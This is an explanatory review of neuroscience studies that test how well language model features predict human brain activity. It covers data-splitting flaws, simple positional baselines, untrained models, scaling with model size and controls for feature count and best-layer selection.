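GPT-2 XL still predicted brain activity with contiguous splits, but it was unclear what in that activity it was predicting. Hadidi and colleagues built another simple baseline for each dataset. For the passages, it contained each sentence's position in its passage and its number of words. For the sentences, it contained only each word's position, from first to eighth. For the stories, it contained the number of words in each two-second chunk and a signal that rises at the start of a story, then stays flat. Antonello and colleagues had noticed such a rise in brain activity during the first 100 seconds of their own stories and removed that stretch from their test data.

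This baseline matched static word vectors on the passages, performed about as well as contextual models on the sentences and outperformed them on the stories. Hadidi and colleagues then added GloVe, a set of static word vectors, to the baseline for the passages. Together, they accounted for over 85% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained. GloVe didn't improve the baseline on the other two datasets, where the baseline alone accounted for over 80% of the variance GPT-2 XL explained on the sentences and nearly 100% on the stories. Adding GPT-2 XL to these baselines significantly improved predictions for only about 3.4% of voxels in the passage dataset, 4.7% of electrodes in the sentence dataset and none of the 60 brain regions in the story dataset. Results were similar for a bidirectional Transformer, an RWKV network and a Llama model.

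*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the re-test, analysed the two experiments in the passage dataset separately. The table shows the share of variance that different features explained in held-out passages.

| Features | First experiment (384 sentences) | Second experiment (243 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 1.34% | 3.14% |
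| Position, length and static word vectors | 2.48% | 3.95% |
| GPT-2 XL alone | 3.15% | 3.71% |

The simple features predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL in the second experiment. GPT-2 XL was ahead in the first, and some of its lead came from context. Feghhi and colleagues narrowed the gap further by adding features that represent sentence structure and features that separate the senses of an ambiguous word, such as a computer mouse and a live one.

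The near-100% figure for the stories means much less than it appears, because GPT-2 XL explained almost none of the brain activity for them. Feghhi and colleagues found that it didn't predict activity in any of the 60 regions significantly better than a constant guess. As Hadidi and colleagues point out, the percentage is unstable when the total is close to zero.

Hadidi and colleagues accept that word position may stand in for real language processing in the sentence dataset. Activity at many electrodes there rises from the first word to the last, and the researchers who recorded it attributed the rise to the brain building up the meaning of the sentence. But a feature that counts words would predict the same rise without representing any meaning. Hadidi and colleagues dispute that a high brain score shows a shared way of processing language, since a word counter can score nearly as high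 on these datasets.

The same overlap weakens studies that used the passages to test which kind of linguistic information is responsible for the match. In the re-test, sentence position and length alone accounted for about 55% of what GloVe explained and over 80% of what a set of grammatical features explained. Almost any description of these sentences will partly reflect their position and length.

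### Why untrained models scored well

With contiguous splits, position and word rate accounted for over 98% of the variance that untrained GPT-2 XL explained in each dataset. Adding the untrained model to this baseline didn't significantly improve predictions for any voxel, electrode or region.

Feghhi and colleagues explain how a network with random weights can represent sentence length and position. Each layer of GPT-2 contains a function called GELU, which turns numbers that average zero into numbers that average slightly more than zero. When researchers add up the features of all the tokens in a sentence, this small excess accumulates, so the total reflects the number of tokens. GPT-2 also adds a list of numbers to each token based on its position in the text. In an untrained model these lists are random, but they are the same for every passage, so sentences at the same point in different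 passages get similar features.

The debate over untrained models is not completely settled. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), which Schrimpf co-supervised, used the stricter test of holding out whole topics of the passage dataset. This halved the raw scores of trained models and cut those of untrained models even more. But untrained models still scored about half as high as trained ones, which the paper attributes to the untrained models' ability to combine information across words.

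The two sets of results can both be right. Hadidi and colleagues agree that untrained models score above zero, but argue that position and length explain why. Two findings by AlKhamissi and colleagues are compatible with that explanation. An untrained Transformer block scored highest when it combined attention with information about each token's position, and averaging the features of all the tokens worked better than using only the last token's. If position and length do explain the scores, untrained models are weak evidence that the Transformer design is brain-like, because many other designs could represent position and length equally well.

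### Beyond the three datasets

Hadidi and colleagues identified eight studies that used shuffled splits, and only one of them clearly said so. The affected results include a report that instruction tuning makes models more brain-like and a report that models match the brain well after training on only as much text as a child might encounter. The second looks particularly doubtful because a control trained on no text did as well as GPT-2 XL under the same kind of split. Shuffling is less common with other datasets, where only one of the 28 studies that Hadidi and colleagues reviewed had used it.

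Shuffling does inflate scores on other recordings. Binhuraib and colleagues found substantially higher scores with shuffled splits than with contiguous ones in data from 18 people who heard a 56-minute story and 49 who heard *The Little Prince*. Scores fell a little further when the team also dropped the scans on either side of each boundary between training and test data, where the response to one block can spill over into the next. Newer work often includes such precautions. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), for example, held out blocks of time and compared language models with random features that drift at the same rate.

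Hadidi and colleagues stress that the negative result about next-word prediction applies only to the three original datasets. These have few participants and short or artificial texts, and in the passage experiments the regressions estimated weights for 1,600 GPT-2 XL features from a few hundred sentences. Ridge regression limits overfitting but doesn't eliminate it, and the remaining overfitting would lower large models' brain scores most. If large models also tend to predict words best, this could hide a real link between next-word prediction and brain score.

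Other evidence is mixed but leans towards a positive correlation. Hadidi and colleagues cite one study that found the correlation within families of models but not between them, and another in which brain scores eventually stopped tracking next-word prediction as training continued. Several studies with longer, more natural stories and more data have found that models which predict words better also predict brain activity better. Those studies mostly compare models of different sizes, so it is unclear how much the number of features contributes to the result.

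Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that the brain works by predicting words. Antonello and Huth (2024) offer another explanation in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn about parts of speech, the topic of the text and which nouns the pronouns refer to. These features are useful for many language tasks, which is why developers can adapt next-word predictors for summarising or answering questions. A brain that used similar information for something other than prediction would also match such a model.

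Models that predict words about equally well can still differ in how well they predict brain activity. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting the words of the same texts well. These models did worse on language tasks than closely matched models, especially on tasks involving meaning and grammar.

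## Does making a model larger improve its prediction of brain activity?

Larger models predict brain responses to long, natural stories better, up to a size that differs from study to study. In 2023, Antonello and colleagues tested models far larger than GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was, to their knowledge, the largest model previously used to predict brain responses to natural language. They compared six OPT models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on their 20-hour brain recordings of three podcast listeners. The average correlation between predicted and recorded activity rose by about 15% from the smallest model to the one with 30 billion parameters, but the two larger models did no better.

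The rise was logarithmic, which means that each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same amount. Antonello and colleagues put that amount at 4.4% of the smallest model's score. For a model with *N* parameters, where *N*₀ is 125 million,

$$\text{score}(N) \approx \text{score}(N_0)\left(1 + 0.044\,\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}\right)$$

Doubling a model's size raises its average correlation by only 1.3%. If the smallest model's average correlation were 0.200, a model with 1.25 billion parameters would score about 0.209, and one with 12.5 billion about 0.218. These two gains are equal, but the first takes about 1.1 billion extra parameters and the second over 11 billion.

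The 4.4% figure probably understates the gain below 30 billion parameters. The 15% rise over that range is about 6% per tenfold increase in size. The lower figure presumably comes from fitting one line to all six models, including the two for which predictions had stopped improving with size.

Collecting more brain data improved prediction far more than enlarging the model did. When Antonello and colleagues trained the smallest OPT model's regressions on ten times as many stories, its score rose by 122%. But extra recordings help the regression find better weights for the same features, whereas a larger language model supplies different features.

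The amount of text a model was trained on may also matter. The best of Meta's LLaMA models predicted brain activity about 5% better than the best OPT model, roughly the gain from a tenfold increase in size. Antonello and colleagues suspect this is because LLaMA was trained on more text, 1.4 trillion tokens compared with OPT's 180 billion.

### Which parts of the brain benefit

*fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, 2024) compared how well 28 base models from eight families, ranging from 124 million to 14.2 billion parameters, predicted the brain activity of 49 English speakers who listened to *The Little Prince* for about an hour and a half. The study averaged the recordings across listeners, which cancels much of the noise, and focused on the quarter of voxels that responded most consistently from one listener to another. In those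 voxels, the average brain score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.95). Part of the rise may come from giving each voxel the score of its best layer, which favours models with more layers.

With so many models, they could also fit a line for each voxel relating its score to model size. The steepest lines were in the left angular gyrus, near the back of the brain's language areas, and in two areas on the inner surfaces of the hemispheres, the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex. The slopes were gentler in the middle temporal and inferior frontal areas, which are closer to the core of the language network. The three areas with the steepest slopes also do things other than language, but they are involved in the highest levels of comprehension, such as following how the parts of a story connect. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier therefore suggest that size mainly improves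 a model's handling of meaning and context. They are cautious because one brain area can serve many functions.

About 90% of people rely mainly on the left hemisphere for language, but earlier encoding models had mostly predicted activity in both hemispheres equally well. The smallest GPT-2 model in the same study did too. Larger models predicted both hemispheres better, but the left improved more, and the gap widened with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.89).

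The gap between left- and right-hemisphere scores still grew with model size after Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier divided each voxel's score by its consistency across listeners. This correction matters because recordings from the left hemisphere are somewhat more consistent, which could make better models appear to predict that side better. The gap did not grow with size in untrained models. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, scores were higher in the right hemisphere before training and in the left hemisphere after it. Recordings from 35 Chinese and 28 French listeners showed the same pattern, though with far fewer models. The evidence for individuals is thinner because the researchers had time to analyse only five people. Across the whole brain, the gap grew significantly in three of them.

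This is good evidence that the gain from size isn't just a side effect of having more features. Extra features should improve the regression's predictions on both sides of the brain, and they wouldn't explain why the gap appears only with training.

### Electrodes and models trained on the same text

Most of the model families in these fMRI studies differ in their training text as well as their size. Zhuoqiao Hong and colleagues addressed this problem and the slowness of fMRI in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (2026). They recorded from electrodes on the brains of 10 epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. In a preliminary test, they used static word vectors to find 160 electrodes, in eight of the patients, that responded to the words. For each electrode, ridge regressions predicted the strength of fast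 electrical activity at 161 moments, from two seconds before each word began to two seconds after. They tested these predictions on contiguous tenths of the podcast.

Hong and colleagues compared models from four families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Llama 2), with 82 million to 70 billion parameters. Brain scores rose with the logarithm of model size, as in fMRI studies by Antonello's team and by Gao and colleagues. Scores levelled off at around 7 billion parameters, and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model scored lower.

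The GPT-Neo family gives the cleanest comparison because its four models, from 125 million to 20 billion parameters, were trained on the same text. The largest predicted brain activity significantly better than the smallest at most moments from two seconds before a word to about half a second after it. Bigger models predicted activity significantly better than the smallest at about a third of the 160 electrodes. In one area of the frontal lobe and one at the tip of the temporal lobe, prediction stopped improving at 1.3 billion parameters. The comparison is imperfect because the largest model splits words into tokens differently from the other three.

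Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, compared the eight identically trained Pythia models with brain recordings from three people listening to 10 hours of audiobooks. The recordings used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the faint magnetic fields of active nerve cells from outside the head. The match between models and brains rose with the logarithm of model size, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and tended to level off among the largest models. The regression predicted the model's features from the brain recordings, the reverse of the usual direction, and used the same 50 features for every model.

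Raugel and colleagues also checked whether a model's early layers resemble the brain's first response to a word and its deeper layers resemble the later responses. For the smallest model, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time at which it best matched the brain was 0.44, which was not significant. For the largest, it was 0.96.

Size also changes which layers match the brain best. In the smallest GPT-Neo model, brain scores peaked about three-quarters of the way through, around layer 9 of 12. In the 20-billion-parameter model, scores for most electrodes peaked within the first quarter, by layer 11 of 44. Most of the larger model's extra layers therefore come after the ones that best match the brain.

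Hong and colleagues explain the shift with a theory from *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024), by Cheng and Antonello. In this theory, a model's earlier layers build an increasingly abstract representation of the text, and its later layers use it to predict the next word. Features for predicting a particular word are less useful for predicting brain activity, so scores peak between the two phases. Large models may need about as many layers as small ones to build the representation, and either use the rest for prediction or barely use them. However, the strength of the shift varied between model families. Antonello and colleagues found that LLaMA models peaked early, while OPT models peaked about three-quarters of the way through. A model's training may therefore affect which layer best predicts brain activity as much as its size does.

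### Are three billion parameters enough?

Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, looked for the smallest model that predicts brain activity as well as a large one. They tested base models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 families, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, on fMRI recordings of nine people listening to radio stories, and divided each score by an estimate of the noise ceiling. In the Qwen family, the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter models had the same average score, 0.073 above that of the 1.5-billion one. The 7-billion model scored slightly, but not significantly, lower than the 3-billion one. The other two families showed the same pattern, as did recordings of the nine people reading the stories.

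*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compared models of about 7 billion parameters with models of 13 to 14 billion from the same three families. It reported no systematic gain in how well the larger models predicted the *Little Prince* brain recordings.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier also found that among their ten largest models, all above 3 billion parameters, brain score no longer correlated significantly with parameter count (r = 0.30). It still correlated strongly with two measures of capability: perplexity (r = −0.86) and HellaSwag, a benchmark of language understanding (r = 0.83). Newer models can be much more capable than older ones of the same size or larger. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, for example, beats the 13-billion-parameter OPT model on many language tasks. This suggests that the plateau at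 3 billion arises partly because parameter count measures capability poorly, although ten models from different families can't establish that firmly.

That doesn't explain the Qwen result, because within one family the larger model should also be the more capable one. A more likely reason is that Oota and colleagues gave each model only the last 20 words of the story. The shortened-context tests on reading times showed that larger models make more use of distant words, so a short context removes some of their advantage. Longer contexts also improve brain predictions. With a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, Raugel and colleagues found that the match kept improving up to 1,000 words of context, though more slowly after 50. *TRIBE* (2025), which predicts the brain activity of people watching videos, reports gains up to 1,024 words with no sign of levelling off.

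Oota and colleagues also compressed their models. One method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits, and another, pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score, as a share of the estimated ceiling, hardly changed:

| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.924 |
| Quantized with AWQ | 0.933 |
| Quantized with SmoothQuant | 0.930 |
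| Quantized with GPTQ | 0.910 |
| 10% of weights deleted | 0.910 |
| 25% of weights deleted | 0.908 |
| 50% of weights deleted | 0.907 |

Oota and colleagues conclude that compression is mostly harmless, except for GPTQ. That exception is not clear in the 3-billion-parameter model, where GPTQ scored no lower than the pruning they describe as preserving alignment, and none of the quantized versions differed significantly from the original. In the 7-billion-parameter model, GPTQ scored significantly lower than the original. Deleting half the weights caused a marked drop in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, presumably because it had fewer weights to spare.

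### Why the gain stops

The five main studies put the plateau at very different sizes.

| Study | People | Listening per person | Recording | Largest model | Gain levels off near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oota and colleagues | 9 | 11 short stories | fMRI | 14 billion | 3 billion |
| Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier | 49, averaged | 1.5 hours | fMRI | 14 billion | 3 billion |
| Hong and colleagues | 10 | 0.5 hours | ECoG | 70 billion | 7 billion |
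| Raugel and colleagues | 3 | 10 hours | MEG | 12 billion | the largest tested |
| Antonello and colleagues | 3 | 20 hours | fMRI | 175 billion | 30 billion |

Among the fMRI studies, the plateau came at the largest model size in the one with by far the most data per person. This fits the explanation Antonello and colleagues prefer, that the widest models have too many features for the available recordings. Their 30-billion-parameter OPT model gave the regression 28,672 predictors, fewer than the roughly 33,000 measurements, but the next size up had more predictors than measurements. There is a similar coincidence in the podcast study, where the regressions learned from about 4,500 words at a time and models with around 7 billion parameters typically have 4,096 features per layer.

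This explanation is incomplete, however. The larger LLaMA model did no better than the smaller one, even though it had 32,768 predictors, slightly fewer than the number of measurements. Antonello and colleagues also report that larger models tended to do better even with about an hour of recordings. An hour yields fewer than 2,000 measurements, and every model in the comparison had more predictors than that.

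Hong and colleagues suggest a different reason, that the podcast contained too little language to reveal what the largest models had learned. Large models pick up rare and subtle patterns, each of which may occur only once or twice in 5,000 words. That would explain why perplexity on the podcast kept falling beyond 7 billion parameters while brain scores did not rise. The text may also have been too easy. Three of the five studies used radio stories and podcasts and a fourth used a children's book, and a model with 3 billion parameters can already meet most of the demands of such text.

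*TRIBE*'s predictions improved with every addition to its training recordings. *Cephalonauts One* (2026), a new dataset with 30 hours of recordings from each of three people, shows the same for the reverse task of working out from brain activity what a person heard. If a lack of data is hiding the benefits of model size, the gap between, say, a 7-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model should widen as recordings accumulate, but neither result tests this.

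Another possibility is that the models have reached the noise ceiling. Oota and colleagues' scores of about 0.92 suggest this, but the researchers included voxels with ceilings as low as 0.05, where a small error in estimating the ceiling changes the score a lot. They also estimated the ceiling by predicting one person's brain activity from other people's. Brains differ, so a perfect model of that person could exceed this ceiling.

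Noise ceilings estimated from repeated playings of a story can also be too low. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, derived formulas for four common estimators and found that existing methods underestimate the true ceiling in various settings. The method that Antonello and colleagues used, for example, treats any difference between playings as noise, so its estimate is too low if a listener's response to the story itself changes from one playing to the next. For voxels with very weak signals, the estimate can instead be too high.

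Even if the ceiling estimates are accurate, they don't explain the plateau at 30 billion parameters. Antonello and colleagues found that their best OPT model was close to the ceiling in the precuneus and some auditory and prefrontal areas, but well below it in the angular gyrus. Models trained only on text can't capture some of the remaining signal, because the auditory cortex responds to the sound of a voice as well as its words. Adding features from Whisper, a speech recognition model, improved predictions there.

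Finally, the largest models may have stopped becoming more brain-like. Their extra layers contribute little to brain scores, which would fit with that. But a flat brain score is weak evidence, because an encoding model picks out the features that help predict brain activity. A language model that kept those features could gain many abilities that people lack without its score falling.

A few combinations of a model's features may be enough to predict brain activity. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, searched for the combinations that predict it best, using recordings from the same podcast, a film and a set of fMRI stories. The number of combinations needed to match the full set of features was only 1 to 3% of the model's original number of features, or about 20 on average for the podcast. Predictions of reading times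 use only one surprisal per word, so they don't allow this kind of selection. Among OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters, larger ones predicted brain activity better, but their surprisals fit reading times worse.

### Models that nobody has compared with a brain

The largest model in these studies is the 175-billion-parameter OPT, from 2022. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as OPT and 40 times as many as the largest Llama 2 in the podcast study. These ratios give only a rough idea of the difference in capability.

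Kimi K3 has open weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download it, run it and record its internal activity. The weights alone would fill 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. Outside researchers mostly cannot record the internal activity of the strongest models. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on one capability index at the start of September were closed. Their developers sell access to the output but keep the weights private, so outside researchers have no internal activity to use as features in an encoding model.

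Researchers could close most of the gap between the tested models and the strongest ones by using open models, so lack of access to closed models is not the main reason for it. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The podcast study appeared in September 2026 but tested nothing newer than Llama 2, from 2023, and Oota and colleagues tested nothing larger than 14 billion parameters.

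If the logarithmic trend resumed beyond 30 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in size would raise the brain score by 4.4% of the smallest OPT model's score. A model the size of Kimi K3 is almost 100 times larger than the 30-billion-parameter model, so its brain score would be higher by about 9% of the smallest model's score. If the plateau is real, its score would be no higher. Telling a resumed trend from a plateau would take recordings precise enough to detect a difference of that size, from people listening to much more language than a 30-minute podcast.

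## Does size still help when every model gets the same number of features?

The larger models that predicted brain activity better also had more layers and supplied the regressions with more features per layer. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, the podcast study by Hong and colleagues, the number of features per layer ranged from 768 in the smallest model to 8,192 in the largest, which had 70 billion parameters. The number of layers ranged from 6 to 80. Several teams have tried to remove these advantages, with conflicting results.

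### What extra features add

Extra features can improve a regression's fit even when they are random. If each of *n* words is assigned *k* random numbers, a regression fitted to predict *n* brain measurements from them will explain about *k*/*n* of the variance in those same measurements. The podcast regressions were fitted to about 4,500 words at a time, so 768 random features would explain about 17% of the variance, 4,096 would explain 91%, and 8,192 would explain all of it.

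Testing on held-out data removes this advantage. Random numbers have no relation to new measurements, so their predictions for new words will have a correlation of about zero with the recordings, however many features there are. Fitting noise can also produce erratic predictions that hide a real signal, and ridge regression limits this problem. Hong and colleagues used both held-out data and ridge regression, and cite them as a reason to think that their gain from size is not a trivial result of larger models being more complex.

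Neither precaution helps much if the features reflect something superficial about the text. Suppose a voxel responds only to word length. A network with random weights reads the text, and each of its features has a correlation of 0.32 with word length but is otherwise unrelated to the others. A regression that combines ten such features can predict word length with a correlation of 0.73, and one that combines a hundred can reach 0.96. These predictions would hold up on new stories, although the network has learned nothing about language. A wider network can predict the voxel better because it provides more features to combine.

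### The luck of the best layer

Keeping only the best layer favours deeper models, as a second invented example shows. Suppose one model has 12 layers and another has 80. Every layer has a true score of 0.100, and measurement error typically moves each layer's score up or down by 0.010, independently of the others. On average, the best layer will score 0.116 in the first model and 0.124 in the second. The deeper model looks 7% better, which is more than the 4.4% that Antonello and colleagues reported for a tenfold increase in parameters.

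The real bias is probably smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar features and the researchers score them on the same recordings. If the correlation between layers' errors is 0.9, the best score will average 0.105 for the shallower model and 0.108 for the deeper one, and the deeper model's advantage falls to about 2%.

Many studies choose the best layer separately for each voxel or electrode, as in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026). Each choice biases the score upwards, so averaging over thousands of voxels doesn't remove the bias. Hong and colleagues took each electrode's best score over all layers and all 161 time points around a word. There were 1,932 scores to choose from for the smallest GPT-Neo model and 7,084 for the largest, though many of them were nearly the same.

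In *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026), the number of layers and the number of parameters had a correlation of 0.94 across models, so the bias from picking each model's best layer could in principle create a link between size and brain score by itself. To avoid this, the study chose each model's layer using four-fifths of the participants and then scored it on the remaining fifth.

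### Three ways to match the features

Hong and colleagues reduced every model to 50 features using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most from word to word. AlKhamissi and colleagues picked 128 units from each model that responded more to sentences than to strings of non-words, much as researchers locate the language network in a person. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, kept all the features but subtracted the score of an untrained copy of the same model, which has the same number of features.

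| Study | Models | Human data | Result after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Four families, 82 million to 70 billion parameters | ECoG during a podcast | Scores still rise with the logarithm of size |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Eight Pythia models, 14 million to 6.9 billion | Five sets of brain recordings | Average score falls from 1 billion parameters upwards |
| Lin and colleagues | Seven Pythia models, 70 million to 12 billion | Three sets of reading times and two of fMRI | The gain from training shrinks with size |

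The 50-component result is the best evidence that the number of features does not explain the whole gain. With 50 features and about 4,500 words, every model has the same, very limited capacity to fit noise. But the reduction does not change the number of layers, so deeper models keep any advantage they get from having more layers from which to choose the best one.

Scores were also much lower with 50 components than with all the features. One reason may be that the components that vary most are not necessarily the ones most relevant to brain activity. Paris and Finn found that about 20 combinations of features were enough for the same podcast, but they had chosen those combinations for how well they predicted brain activity. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) shows mathematically that the error in predicting neural activity depends both on how many directions a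 model's features vary in and on whether the neural signal lies along those directions. In many of its comparisons between models, the second factor accounted for most of the difference. Giving two models the same number of components therefore doesn't make the comparison fair.

The other reason may be a flaw in the method. To avoid leakage, Hong and colleagues calculated the components separately for the training and test parts of the podcast. The usual practice is to find the components in the training data and apply the same ones to the test data. When they are calculated separately, the seventh component in one part may describe a different property from the seventh in the other, or the same property with its sign reversed. The weights the regression learned in training then don't match the test components. This would lower the scores, possibly by different amounts for small and large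 models.

### A fixed number of language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues object that using a whole layer's features favours larger models. With 128 units per model, they found no reliable relationship between size and brain score, and the average score declined across the four models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. Selecting 1,024 or 4,096 units raised the scores slightly and left the models in nearly the same order.

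Using the same number of units for every model may put large models at a disadvantage, however. Pythia's 70-million-parameter model has 6 layers of 512 units, so 128 units are about 4% of the network. The 6.9-billion-parameter model has 32 layers of 4,096 units, so 128 units are about 0.1%. If a large model spreads its knowledge of language over more units, a small sample will miss more of it. Even 4,096 units are only 3% of the larger model. The test for choosing units may also matter. A unit that responds more to sentences than to non-words may be tracking grammar or familiar words, whereas Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier suggest that size mainly improves how a model handles meaning and context.

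The conflict with the podcast study may also come from differences in the recordings. AlKhamissi and colleagues divided each score by an estimate of the noise ceiling and averaged over five datasets, which contributed unequally. They published separate scores for each dataset for SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters outside the Pythia family. At the first training checkpoint, it scored 1.00 on the written passages, 0.78 on the eight-word sentences and 0.47 on a set of 1,000 six-word sentences, but only 0.19 and 0.04 on the two sets of spoken stories. If the Pythia models follow the same pattern, their average mostly reflects short written texts. The studies in which size helped used long spoken stories, and in the fMRI recordings of *The Little Prince*, the gain with size was steepest outside the core language areas that AlKhamissi and colleagues tried to match.

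### Subtracting an untrained model

Lin and colleagues first reproduced the usual result. They used the final-layer features of 25 models from five families to predict reading times from Natural Stories, Dundee and Provo. The widest model, the 66-billion-parameter OPT, had 9,216 features. They also predicted two sets of fMRI recordings, one of 78 people listening to the Natural Stories texts and one, previously used by Schrimpf and colleagues, of people reading short passages. Larger models predicted significantly better on three of the five datasets, but there was no significant trend on Dundee or the listening recordings.

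They then compared each Pythia model before and after training. They took features from a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way through the network and from the last layer. Because they used the same four depths for every model, no model had extra chances to include a layer that predicted well by luck. The smallest model had 512 features and the largest 5,120. At all four depths, larger untrained models predicted people's responses better on every dataset except the story recordings.

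Trained models scored higher than untrained ones, but the margin narrowed as models grew. It shrank significantly in 14 of the 20 comparisons (five datasets at four depths) and non-significantly in the other six. On Provo and both fMRI datasets, the margin fell to about zero at a few billion parameters. Lin and colleagues found the same trend when they measured variance explained instead of correlation, and when they divided by the noise ceiling, which they could do for two of the datasets.

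They explain the untrained models' success by comparing them to reservoir computing, a technique in which a large network with random connections mixes its inputs in many ways and a simple regression picks out the useful mixtures. This is similar to the word-length example, but with thousands of features instead of a hundred. They conclude that as models get larger, they may process sentences less like humans do. In their review, López-Cardona and colleagues weigh this result against several studies that found gains with size, and still judge that alignment tends to rise with scale, though scale does not fully explain it.

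Suppose a small model scores 0.05 untrained and 0.10 trained, and a large one scores 0.12 untrained and 0.14 trained. The large model predicts people better, but training added only 0.02 to its score, compared with 0.05 for the small one. The gain from training is the better measure of what a model learned. But subtracting the untrained score also removes credit for anything useful the model learned that random features happen to reflect too. For example, a trained model may represent a word's position in the sentence because position matters for grammar, but it would get no credit for this if the untrained copy reflected position by accident.

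Lin and colleagues' data split could also have helped the untrained models. For the passages, they followed Schrimpf and colleagues in using a shuffled split. A control model with no language in it had matched GPT-2 XL under such a split, so it isn't surprising that untrained networks matched trained ones. Each regression for the passages also had only 195 or 308 sentences to learn from, fewer than the 512 features of the smallest model. The team repeated the analysis with ridge regression, but used penalties of 0.1 and 1, which are tiny for a regression with thousands of standardised features.

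The reading-time data may have a similar weakness. Natural Stories has only about 10,000 words, but the regressions were fitted to 384,984 reading times, because many people read the same words. If the held-out data included other readers' times for those same words, a regression could do well by learning the average time for each word. By the same *k*/*n* rule as before, 5,120 random features would explain around half of the variance between 10,000 words, and here that would carry over to the other readers. As the number of features approached the number of words, trained and untrained features would do this almost equally well, so the benefit of training would seem to shrink with size.

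The study therefore gives researchers a strong reason to report results for an untrained model of the same size beside every trained one. It is weaker evidence that larger models process language less like people. Testing on whole held-out passages and stories would show how much of the trend remains.

### Destroying the link to the brain

Another kind of control leaves the models unchanged and breaks the connection between the brain data and the text. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained three Pythia models further on the 627 sentences of the passage dataset, with an extra objective that pushed each model's features to arrange the sentences as the brain responses did. The score was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which, like representational similarity analysis, compares how two systems arrange the same items. It equals 1 when the arrangements are identical.

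For the 160-million-parameter model, the extra objective raised the score from 0.095 to 0.337, against an estimated ceiling of 0.54. Rahbar then repeated the training after shuffling the brain responses among the sentences, and again after replacing them with random noise. Both models still scored about 0.31 against the real brain data. Across the three model sizes, training on shuffled or random targets produced between 83 and 92% of the score. The real brain data added a further 0.028, 0.068 and 0.064, from the smallest model to the largest. These gains are small but statistically reliable.

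A further test used no language model. Rahbar had reduced the brain data to 128 components, and a shuffled copy of the data scored 0.204 against the original, which is almost exactly 128 divided by 627. With 32, 64 and 256 components, the scores were 0.051, 0.102 and 0.409, again close to *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of components and *n* is the number of sentences. Much as in the example of random features, two unrelated sets of *k* directions overlap by about *k*/*n* in a space with one dimension per sentence. Researchers can calculate this baseline before training a model, and a CKA score means little without it.

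The 83 to 92% figure doesn't apply to ordinary brain scores, because Rahbar scored the models on the same sentences used to train them, and CKA doesn't involve predicting new recordings. AlKhamissi and colleagues also found CKA unreliable, since it gave a trained model about the same score for random strings of tokens as for the real text and ranked untrained models above trained ones. Correlations from encoding models tested on held-out topics separated real text from random tokens much more clearly.

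Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains? Prediction Scores Are Not Enough*, tested encoding models on held-out data from three datasets of electrode and MEG recordings, one of them a podcast dataset. Each model had to beat both a basic baseline and the best of eight controls. One control was a set of random features equal in number to the model's. Others included random features that drift over time as brain signals do, and the model's own features shifted in time so that they no longer lined up with the words. All 146 final comparisons failed this test. The method did give positive results for a signal that Jia planted in simulated data and, in one dataset, for brain activity compared across repeated runs, so it could detect real structure.

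This is good support for the claim in the subtitle. In 196 of 414 comparisons, a model beat the basic baseline but lost to one of the controls, so a study without those controls could have reported a success. The result is weaker evidence about whether language models carry brain-relevant information. Only 35 of the 414 raw scores were positive, so in most cases there was no successful prediction to explain. Comparing each model with the best of eight controls also puts the model at a disadvantage, because the highest control score is partly luck, just as picking a model's best layer gives the model an advantage.

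Some of the controls also contain a good deal of language information. One substitutes features from another layer of the same model, and another keeps the model's features but restarts its context at each sentence. A model can perform worse than these controls and still have learned something relevant to the brain. Jia acknowledges that strict controls can absorb genuine language signal. The largest model also had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether size helps.

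### Models trained on proteins

In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) tested whether brain scores depend on what a model has learned or only on its having many features and a Transformer design. The test used three models trained on protein sequences. Like BERT, they had learned to fill in missing items, but the items were amino acids instead of words. Parra used these models and 19 models trained on text to predict the fMRI responses of six people to 243 sentences. As a share of the noise ceiling, the protein models scored 0.03 or less, while the weakest text model, XLM-RoBERTa, scored 0.23.

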